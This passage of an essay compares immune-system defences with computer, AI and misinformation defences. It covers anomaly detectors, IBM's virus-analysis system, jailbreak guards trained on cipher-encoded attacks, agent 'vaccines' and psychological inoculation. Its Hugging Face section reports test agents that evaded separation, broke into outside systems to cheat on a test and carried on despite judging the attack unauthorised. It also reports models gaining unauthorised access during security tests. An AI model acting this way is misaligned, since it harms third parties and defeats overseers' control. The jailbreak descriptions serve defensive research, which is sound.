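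Overlap does have one benefit, which is that it reduces the total number of false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, a hundred identical copies would together still flag only 1%, whereas a hundred independent monitors would flag 63%. But the copies would also catch no more threats than a single monitor.

### Different detectors on every computer

Hofmeyr and Forrest built a network defence on these principles and later named it LISYS. They tested it on traffic from 50 computers in the University of New Mexico's computer science department. Each computer held 100 random detectors and could see every connection on the network. The system recorded only the computers and the service involved in each connection.

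New detectors first went through negative selection against the network's traffic. Those that survived each had to match ten times within a limited period before raising an alarm. This rule alone could miss an attack spread over many machines, with only a few odd connections from each. So whenever a detector made its first match, the system lowered the threshold for every detector on that computer, so that weak signs from different sources could add up to an alarm.

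After an alarm, an administrator had a day to confirm it by email. Otherwise, the system treated the alarm as false and deleted the detector that had raised it. If Hofmeyr and Forrest had asked people to report false alarms instead, an intruder could have sent fake reports to remove the detectors that had caught them. Their rule also saved the administrator work, because most alarms were false. But if the administrator ignored a real alarm for a day, the system would delete a working detector without the administrator realizing it.

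The researchers recorded 50 days of traffic, used the first 43 to train the system and tested it on the last seven. Without the ten-match rule or the administrator, the system raised 74 false alarms a day. The ten-match rule cut this to 8, and the administrator cut it to 4, assuming the administrator never confirmed a false alarm. Hofmeyr's dissertation reports fewer than one a day, so the result probably depends a good deal on the settings.

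The team also replayed eight attacks, seven of them real. The system detected seven of the eight when every computer read connections in the same format, and all eight when each computer shuffled the bits in its own way, imitating the differences in how people's cells display fragments. One extra attack is slight evidence, but the system also caught more of each attack's connections, 43% on average instead of 28%. The most it could have caught was 61%, because the rest looked normal. These results support giving detectors different views of the same evidence, although Stibor later found that shuffling can put holes in the wrong places.

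The test was easier than real use in one respect. Hofmeyr and Forrest removed about a third of the recorded connections, including those of web servers, because servers kept contacting new computers and had no stable normal behaviour.

### How many detectors each threat deserves

LISYS made its detectors at random and took no account of which attacks were common. *How a Well-Adapted Immune System Is Organized* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2015) calculates how a body with a limited number of receptors should divide them among pathogens. It finds that the body should give rare pathogens a larger share of its receptors than their share of infections, though still fewer receptors than common pathogens.

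The simplest version of their result is easy to derive. Suppose threat i makes up a fraction q<sub>i</sub> of all encounters and receives a fraction d<sub>i</sub> of the detectors. Doubling its detectors halves the average wait for a match, so the delay is proportional to 1/d<sub>i</sub>. If harm grows in proportion to the delay, the average harm is proportional to

q<sub>1</sub>/d<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>/d<sub>2</sub> + …

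A small increase in d<sub>i</sub> reduces this sum at a rate of q<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. In the best division, that rate must be the same for every threat, or else moving a detector from one threat to another would reduce the harm. Each d<sub>i</sub> is therefore proportional to the square root of q<sub>i</sub>:

d<sub>i</sub> = √q<sub>i</sub> / (√q<sub>1</sub> + √q<sub>2</sub> + …)

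If one threat makes up 99% of encounters and another makes up 1%, the square roots of their frequencies are 0.995 and 0.1, so the rare threat should get 0.1/1.095, or about 9%, of the detectors. The average harm is then 1.2 units. It would rise to 2 units if the rare threat got only 1% of the detectors, matching its frequency, or if the detectors were split equally.

The rare threat's share of the detectors depends on how much harm delay causes. If harm grows with the square of the delay, the rule uses cube roots and the rare threat gets 18%. If each hour of delay does 100 times as much harm for the rare threat as for the common one, the rare threat gets half. The 9% also depends on there being only one other threat. If 100 threats each made up 1% of encounters, each would get 1% of the detectors.

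Mayer and colleagues also showed that a body can reach the best division of receptors without a planner, through receptors competing for pathogens. Something similar happens with fraud, because banks face it daily and pay for detectors that reduce their losses. But attempted biological attacks are too rare for anyone to learn from experience how much to spend on detecting them, so somebody has to decide in advance.

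The rule has two further weaknesses as a guide for society. It assumes that the frequency of each threat is fixed, but human attackers can switch to threats that defenders neglect. It also assumes that a threat keeps doing harm until a detector finds it, which fits a long-running fraud better than a single irreversible act.

### Who noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face

All the computers in LISYS received the same traffic, but companies mostly see only their own systems. In a July 2026 incident, two companies each held part of the evidence.

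OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents and intended to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

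The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | That team, but not the leaders who handled the July alarm |
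| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alarm led responders to an internal server that agents had taken over | OpenAI's security staff and, a day later, the maker of the server's software |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its security tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them | Hugging Face |
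| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Law enforcement and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Both companies, neither aware of the connection |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face on 20 July |
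| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about two days after it began. Its software used a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the system failed to raise the alarm's severity even though several layers of the defence produced signals. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probes were each too weak to justify escalation. LISYS dealt with this kind of problem by lowering its thresholds after scattered first matches. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

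OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents using a message board. More detectors would probably not have helped much, because alarms went off on 27 June and 5 July and people investigated both. The information didn't reach people who could see what it meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

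OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer in its products but wasn't running it in these tests. When the company later ran it on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for that trial, so we can't tell how much attention those alarms would have received among everything else the reviewer flagged.

The agents could read one another's messages. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. This suggests that copies of a model can share bad judgement as well as blind spots. It was not a test of designs like ALIGN's, in which AI agents watch each other, because nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors.

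Hugging Face also ran into a false alarm that commercial AI models shared. Its staff wanted the models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Switching to another commercial model didn't help. The staff finally ran an openly published model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

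### Pooling warnings between companies

Although Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July was incomplete, it prompted OpenAI to get in touch the next day, and the two companies could later compare their findings. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its own agents' work. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners.

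Public registers collect reports like these, but they depend on somebody publishing first. The AI Incident Database's editors opened *Incident 1604* (2026), its entry on the attack on Hugging Face, on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's announcement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news reports. These records help researchers count incidents and find patterns, but they can't warn a company about an attack that the victim and the source are both keeping quiet.

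Professional networks can add practical advice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, appeared on 27 July. That was quick for a joint document, but still two weeks after the intrusion ended.

An earlier warning would require companies to tell each other about suspicious events before they were sure what had happened. But the company that reports a problem bears most of the burden, while its competitors and their customers get much of the benefit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expected the incident to raise questions about legal liability, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the main US law against hacking. A company's lawyers might well advise it to say as little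 as possible.

Reports can also reveal trade secrets, or flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI let METR's investigators read more than a thousand complete records of agents' behaviour but, to protect its intellectual property, limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. Publishing only some of the details also brings pressure to release the rest. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI industry executives were demanding more details.

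Outside investigators face a related problem if companies can choose whether to let them in. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting researchers to study serious incidents, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. If every outside reviewer depends on the goodwill of the companies it reviews, they may all have the same reason to be lenient, so supposedly independent watchers could fail together.

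Mandatory reporting would reduce these incentives to stay silent, and confidential reports could protect secrets and unfixed flaws. Neither would help with incidents that nobody has noticed. On 30 July, after an automated search of about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records to share with METR.

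## Learning from one attack to stop the next

A warning about an attack helps other organisations only if they can turn it into protection. Somebody has to capture a sample, analyse it, make a remedy, check that the remedy doesn't harm healthy systems, distribute it and keep it for next time. The body does the equivalent through clonal selection and memory, and needs about a week to respond to a new microbe. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM began to automate these steps for computer viruses.

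### IBM's immune system for computers

By 1994 there were about 2,000 viruses for DOS, then the usual operating system for personal computers, and two or three new ones appeared every day. For each one, an expert took the code apart and chose a signature, a string of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes found in every copy of the virus but not in legitimate programs. This could take hours or days. Customers typically received new signatures once a month, and many used software more than a year out of date. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart compared this to relying on a central agency to find and deliver a cure for every new cold.

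He wanted each computer to have its own immune system. A monitor would look for changed files and for behaviour typical of viruses. A changed file alone would not trigger a response, because people often install new software. If the monitor found stronger signs of a virus, the computer would scan for known viruses, and if none matched, it would set a trap.

The trap is a set of decoy programs whose only purpose is to attract viruses. Viruses tend to infect programs that are in use, so the system runs, reads and copies the decoys, and puts them in the folders where common programs are usually stored. Nobody has a reason to alter a decoy, so if one changes, it almost certainly contains a virus.

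The system compares several infected decoys to identify which bytes stay the same in every copy of the virus and how the virus attaches itself to a program. It can use the second finding to repair infected programs. The body kills infected cells because it has plenty of others, but a computer may have only one copy of a program.

The system then chooses a signature. It first discards the parts of the virus that hold data, since these vary more than the instructions do. For each remaining run of 16 or 24 bytes, it estimates the chance that the same run occurs in a legitimate program. To do this, it splits the run into pieces of up to five or eight bytes and counts how often each piece occurs in half a gigabyte of uninfected programs. The run with the lowest estimated chance becomes the signature. Kephart admitted that the estimates are poor, because computer code contains patterns longer than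 the pieces. But they rank the candidates well, and he thought the resulting signatures were better than a typical expert's. His evidence was that IBM's product raised fewer false alarms than its competitors'.

Finally, the system checks the signature against the whole collection of clean programs and tests the repair on infected samples. A human expert also checks the repair before IBM sends it to customers. Kephart describes a computer as "ill" during its first encounter with a virus, because the analysis takes time and processing power, and "immune" afterwards.

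In 1994 the parts that dealt with unknown viruses ran only in IBM's laboratory. A machine there exposed six decoys to each suspected virus, which usually infected two or three of them. Over three years it captured more than 2,000 viruses, and the extractor produced signatures for about 1,500. A prototype that worked out repairs gave useful information for about 90% of the viruses it had processed. With these tools, one expert working half-time could keep up with the new viruses, while some competitors employed a dozen or more analysts. *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks* (Arnold, Chess and colleagues, 1995) is a patent on the method, from monitoring and scanning to decoys.

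Kephart described a "kill signal" that IBM had not yet built. A computer that found a virus would send its neighbours a warning, along with the virus's signature and the repair. Infected neighbours would clean themselves and pass the warning on, while healthy ones would only store the signature, so the warnings would follow the virus's path and stop where it had stopped. Kephart compared this to the campaign against smallpox, in which health workers vaccinated the people around each patient. The kill signal worked extremely well in mathematical models, especially when each computer had few connections or mostly local ones. But a false warning, sent by mistake or by an attacker, could spread the same way, and Kephart left the safeguards against this for later work.

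### Racing a threat that doubles

Suppose a threat doubles every d hours and defenders stop it after t hours. By then it has doubled t/d times, so it has grown by a factor of

2<sup>t/d</sup>

The table shows how much difference the doubling time makes.

| Time until the response works | Doubles every hour | Doubles every day | Doubles every week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 1.4 times | 1.01 times | 1.002 times |
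| 6 hours | 64 times | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| 24 hours | about 17 million times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 7 days | no victims left | 128 times | 2 times |
| 30 days | no victims left | about 1 billion times | 20 times |

Monthly updates were tolerable when viruses travelled on floppy disks, but Kephart already had a much faster example. In 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself across a network, reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of computers in less than a day. If a worm spreads from one computer to 1,000 in 24 hours, the number of infected computers doubles about every 2.4 hours.

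The formula also shows that to keep growth below a factor of G, defenders must respond within d × log<sub>2</sub>G hours. If a threat doubles every hour, they have about 3.3 hours before it is ten times as large. The calculation stops applying once few vulnerable targets remain. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles every hour would fill a million vulnerable computers in about 20 hours, after which the speed of the response no longer affects how many it infects.

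The response time t includes every stage. Suppose a worm doubles every hour, and defenders need 6 hours to notice it, 12 to analyse it, 2 to test a remedy and 4 to install it. The worm grows by a factor of about 17 million in those 24 hours. If AI cuts the analysis to a minute, the response takes about 12 hours and the worm grows by a factor of only about 4,100. Speeding up the analysis further would achieve almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining time goes to noticing the worm and testing and installing the remedy.

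Defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting every computer. As Kephart explains, an infection dies out if each victim infects fewer than one other on average. If each infected computer would otherwise infect two more, immunising just over half of all computers at random should be enough.

### From the laboratory to the product

By 1997 IBM's prototype could usually produce and test a remedy for a virus that infects program files in less than two minutes, and for a macro virus, which infects documents, in about five. IBM estimated that sending an update to 1,000 computers in one organisation would take under half an hour. If the whole response took 40 minutes, a threat that doubled every hour would grow by only about 60% in that time. But the 40 minutes would begin only when the laboratory received a sample, and the software on customers' computers noticed only 65% of new macro viruses.

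By then IBM had given up the idea of a complete immune system on every computer, because the analysis needed a lot of processing power and a collection of infected files. Customers' computers would instead send their samples to a central laboratory, much like the central agency that Kephart had ridiculed. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* describes the resulting product, which the security company Symantec began selling in October 2000 after licensing the technology in 1999. Gateway computers between the customers and the laboratory answered requests about files the laboratory had already examined, so that an epidemic would not flood it with copies of the same virus. A customer's administrator could hold back a sample that contained private data, or test a remedy before installing it. A person took over if the automatic analysis failed.

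These precautions are sensible, but any one of them can take far longer than the two-minute analysis. In *Blended malware defence* (2008), Morton Swimmer, who had helped to design IBM's system, wrote that the delay between a company getting its first sample of a virus and its customers getting the update could still be much longer than the virus took to spread. He called this a well-known problem in the industry. Bussa points out that some damage also can't be repaired, since a virus that overwrites a photograph leaves nothing to restore.

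Attackers also found a way around the system's memory. According to Fortune's *To catch a cyberthief* (2009), criminals had begun to generate malicious software automatically, so that every visitor to a harmful website received a slightly different version. A signature taken from one victim's copy might not match the next victim's. To keep up, a defender has to learn what a family of attacks has in common.

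### Training an AI guard on one example

Developers of AI models have the same problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note that people had broken even the strongest defences within hours of their release. The researchers tested how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it, rather than looking for a defence that would stop every jailbreak.

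The researchers used six types of attack. One type hides a harmful request in a code such as the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. Starting from one successful example, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things in the same style. The researchers used these imitations, together with harmless prompts, to train a guard, a separate model that screens prompts before the main model receives them. They then tested the guard on new requests of the same type and on variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code.

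With one example of each attack type, this training cut the attackers' success rate by 99.6% for the same types and by 93.6% for unseen variants, averaged over three main models. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. About 12% of attacks still succeeded without them, compared with about 1.3% when the guard trained on 1,000 imitations per type. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection.

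In the immune system, B cells improve their receptors by varying the receptors while the target stays the same. Rapid response instead varies the attack and trains a single detector on all the variations.

These results are strong evidence that a guard can learn a family of attacks from one member. They are weaker evidence about completely new types of attack, because Morse code is a close relative of the Caesar cipher. The experiment measured how many examples the guard needed but not how long a developer would take to notice the first one and respond. It also assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them.

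Later systems try to detect unfamiliar attacks automatically. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed the need for this by testing LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain English, but only 12% when they were encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Their own guard measures how far each prompt is from its training prompts and updates itself on the distant ones. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, though the slowest case took 38.

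A system that keeps learning about new attacks may forget what it learned earlier. AdaptiveGuard forgot little, as its score on familiar prompts hardly changed during its updates. After all of them, it scored 85% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 80% for the best alternative.

When AdaptiveGuard flagged a prompt as an unfamiliar attack in these tests, it was right 96.8% of the time. That figure would be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and many harmless prompts are unusual. If the guard also trained on the harmless prompts it flagged, it might learn to block people for writing in an uncommon language or format.

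*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that avoids retraining. It stores numerical records of how the protected model processed past attacks and past harmless prompts, and compares each new prompt with the most similar records of both kinds. One AI agent then drafts a reply, a second reviews it, and the system adds their verdict to its memory. The paper reports 98% accuracy in its abstract but an average of 85% in its introduction, so the true performance is unclear. Letting a system learn from its own verdicts is also risky, because one wrong verdict in the memory could lead to similar errors.

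### Vaccines for AI agents

The 2026 design *Agent-Native Immune System* extends the pipeline from guards to AI agents, which would make their own remedies and share them with one another. Suppose an attacker plants a false note in the memory of an agent that pays invoices, saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. Once the agent or its owner discovers the trick, the agent could write a "vaccine", here a rule to confirm new bank details with a second source. Agents at other companies could install the rule before anyone tried the trick on them.

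Some vaccines would be readable rules like this one. Others would be small adjustments to the calculations inside the model, which should be harder for an attacker to talk the agent out of. But an adjustment made for one model can't simply be copied to an agent that runs on a different model, so rules would be easier to share.

Before an agent used a vaccine, a "Thymus Simulator" would test it on a collection of harmless actions and reject it if it blocked more than a set share of them, typically 1% to 5%. The agent would then send the vaccine to others with a version number, an expiry date and a cryptographic proof of its origin. The expiry date is a good idea because old vaccines could otherwise pile up long after the attacks had stopped. The proof shows only who sent the vaccine, so an agent under an attacker's control could send a harmful one with a valid proof.

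A 1% limit on each vaccine could still allow many false alarms in total, because they add up across vaccines as they do across monitors. Twenty independent vaccines at that limit would together block about 18% of harmless actions. The design requires combined adjustments to the model to stay within the same limit as a single adjustment, so an agent could carry many vaccines only if each blocked far less than 1% of harmless actions.

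All of this is a proposal, and the paper reports no large-scale experiments on how fast agents could make vaccines, how many harmless actions the vaccines would block or how soon attackers would get round them. The tests of rapid response support one step of the proposal, generalising from a single example to a family of attacks. But people chose the examples and ran the training in those tests, so they provide little evidence about whether agents could safely write and distribute remedies by themselves.

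### More flaws than people can fix

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows what happens when AI speeds up only part of the pipeline. Anthropic gives other organisations access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws, and it searches open-source software itself. The process starts with a flaw instead of an attack, but the later stages are similar. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it.

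Confirming the flaws was the first bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000.

Repairs have gone even more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security company VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger. Without duplicates and withdrawn entries, the 2 November ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed, another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, and 193 still waiting to be reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 in the two months to November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

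The ledger probably makes the repairs look worse than they are. Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches. It contains more than 1,600 duplicates, and VulnCheck suggests that other people may have found and fixed some of these flaws first. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Maintainers have also had little time to deal with the most recent reports.

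Anthropic's own dashboard shows more repairs but also a growing backlog. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

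Over 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled.

Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers sign up for *OSS Scanner*, which sends them reports as soon as Anthropic's models produce them, without the company's human review. This removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers, who may already have too much of it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, according to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. This is only one project, but it shows how much work a maintainer can do for a few small repairs.

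AI can write patches too, as the entrants in DARPA's contest showed, but somebody must check that they work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely blocked every known exploit without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. We can't judge from six deliberately difficult cases how well AI handles ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. But these results show why a project can't safely accept a patch just because it passes its tests. Faulty patches can also do new damage, and checking for them puts more work on the same few maintainers.

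Installing patches takes time too. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without waiting for outside maintainers, but customers remain exposed until they install the updates.

Attackers seem to use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The backlog is therefore less alarming, because most unpatched flaws will probably never hurt anyone. But if the share stays the same, doubling the number of known flaws will still roughly double the number that attackers exploit. If maintainers could predict which flaws attackers would exploit, they could prevent most of the harm with a small part of the work.

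### Practising before the first attack

Learning from attacks requires someone to suffer the first one, however fast the analysis is, and that victim has only general defences. IBM's system needed an infected computer, and rapid response needs a jailbreak that has already worked.

For many threats this is acceptable. A bank can survive the first case of a new fraud and use it to protect other customers. But Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer can do great damage. They expect it to work better if an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, or if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word. A developer who responds to the trivial use can block the method before anyone uses it to ask about weapons, much as infection with mild cowpox protected Jenner's patients from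 smallpox.

Vaccines provide such mild first encounters on purpose. Defenders of software and AI models can do something similar with a red-team exercise, in which people or AI systems attack a system with its owner's permission. Any attack that works becomes a sample, so defenders can start the rest of the pipeline before a real attacker discovers the same attack. Anti-virus companies once had an informal version of this. Bussa says that many new kinds of virus were demonstrations that reached the companies before they reached the public, which gave the companies time to prepare. He also asks what would happen if a new kind spread among the public first.

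Red teams can't rule that out, because they find only the attacks they think of and have time to try. Their findings also protect nobody until someone acts on them, just as a vaccine protects nobody until it is given. A red team that adds 100 flaws to a maintainer's backlog of 1,000 may not have made the software any safer.

The threats that most need rehearsal are the hardest to rehearse, because nobody can release a dangerous virus to test the response, and a civilisation can't learn from a disaster that destroys it. Defenders can still practise parts of the response. Testers could order harmless DNA resembling a pathogen fragment to see whether the supplier's screening stops it, and a hospital could switch off its main computers for a day and work from its backups. Each exercise would expose weaknesses in one organisation but reveal little about what happens when many fail in the same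 week.

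## Preparing people to resist manipulation

People can rehearse attacks on their beliefs, much as organisations can rehearse attacks on their computers. Psychologists have tried to prepare people for manipulation roughly as a vaccine prepares the body, by exposing them to a weak version first. They have tested this on tens of thousands of people, so this part of the immune analogy has unusually direct evidence.

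### A vaccine for beliefs

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. He was interested in beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People have never had to defend these beliefs, so a first attack may overturn them easily.

McGuire's treatment has two parts. First, a warning that someone may try to change their minds should motivate people to resist. They then read a weakened version of the attacker's argument and a refutation of it, which gives them counterarguments to use. For example, they might read a weak argument that brushing wears teeth away, followed by the reasons it is wrong. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that this protection extends to arguments the treatment never mentioned, making it broader than immune memory usually is.

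*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes two main types of inoculation. Issue-based inoculation prepares people for one false claim, such as that scientists disagree about the cause of climate change. Somebody has to know the claim in advance, just as signature-based antivirus software has to have a virus's signature to detect it. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to spot a trick that many false claims share, such as presenting two options as the only ones. It can work against claims nobody has made yet, but only if they use that trick.

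### Videos in the laboratory and on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known tests of technique-based inoculation, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five videos of about 90 seconds, each warning viewers about one manipulation technique, explaining it and giving a harmless, funny example. In five experiments, each with about 1,080 Americans, half the participants watched one of the videos and half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

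The table shows how much better the inoculated group did at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. It uses Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Technique | Recognising it | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
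| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

The videos improved people's ability to name a trick (an effect of 0.68) much more than they changed what people said they would share (an effect of 0.22). A randomly chosen person from the inoculated group would do better than one from the other group about 68% of the time at naming tricks and about 56% of the time on sharing.

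The team also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to say which technique it used, if any. Across 22,632 answers, viewers were right about 5% more often than a matched group who hadn't seen the videos. This effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But each view cost about five cents, so an extra correct answer cost roughly a dollar.

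A later Instagram campaign produced a much larger gain. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed young adults in the United Kingdom a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. When they later asked users about a single headline, 60% of the treated group identified the manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the gap was still about 22 points.

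This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Instagram didn't allow full randomisation, only about 1% of users answered, and the treated group included only people who had watched at least half the video. The question had just two possible answers, which means the control group scored worse than chance. Every test headline in both campaigns was manipulative, so viewers could have scored well by always naming the technique from the video.

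### Recognising a trick without being asked

People scrolling through a real feed aren't asked about manipulation. For *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) therefore built a simulated feed and told 3,832 people to use it as they normally would. Partway through, some of them watched the video about emotional language.

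The video had almost no effect on what people read, liked or shared when the feed contained real tweets. It also didn't reduce sharing when the feed mixed invented posts that used several kinds of manipulation. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts (d = 0.16) only when all the posts came from the set written to test emotional manipulation. The real tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, so sharing them wasn't always a mistake. Even so, people seem to apply the video's lesson mainly when the setting reminds them of it.

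*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar finding from five studies with 7,286 people. Inoculation helped them identify emotional manipulation, but they also needed a reminder to think about accuracy before they became better at judging what was true.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether video advertisements changed what people actually posted on Twitter, now X. They targeted 967,640 users and found no meaningful change, but the platform showed the videos to only about 7.5% of those targeted. If the inoculation video had cut its viewers' sharing of bad sources by 10%, the average across the whole treatment group would have fallen by less than 1%. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the video works.

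### How quickly the effect fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants that followed people for about a month. The experiments tested a text about climate science, a video about emotional language, and *Bad News*, an online game in which the player builds a following by spreading fake news.

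| Treatment | Effect at once (d) | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24* | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in the final experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

*Not statistically significant.

The rows aren't directly comparable because each treatment had its own test. In the text experiment, people saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change. Estimates of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80% among people who hadn't read the inoculation text and rose from 85% to 92% among those who had. The text therefore probably taught readers about the consensus as well as the petition.

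Boosters seem to work by refreshing memory. The most effective one, a video that repeated how to spot emotional language, brought the effect to 0.44. A video that only reminded people of the threat was barely more effective than no booster. In the text experiment, the boosted group's advantage over people inoculated once could have been due to chance.

How long the video's effect lasts is uncertain. Another study, which Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite, found that the effect of the emotional-language video faded within 48 hours. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner. An inoculation campaign for an election would have to reach people shortly before they vote, and probably more than once.

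### More discerning or only more suspicious

Someone who starts to reject every headline will reject more false ones, so a test that uses only false headlines can't distinguish this from better judgement. Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators, separates the two. Let F be the share of false headlines that a reader rejects, and T the share of true headlines that the reader wrongly rejects. In the terms used for other detectors, T is the false alarm rate and 1 − F is the miss rate. Then

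discrimination (d′) = z(F) − z(T)

suspicion = [z(F) + z(T)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. (Researchers usually reverse the sign of the second measure and call it response bias.)

Suppose a reader judges 100 false and 100 true headlines before training, and there are two possible results afterwards.

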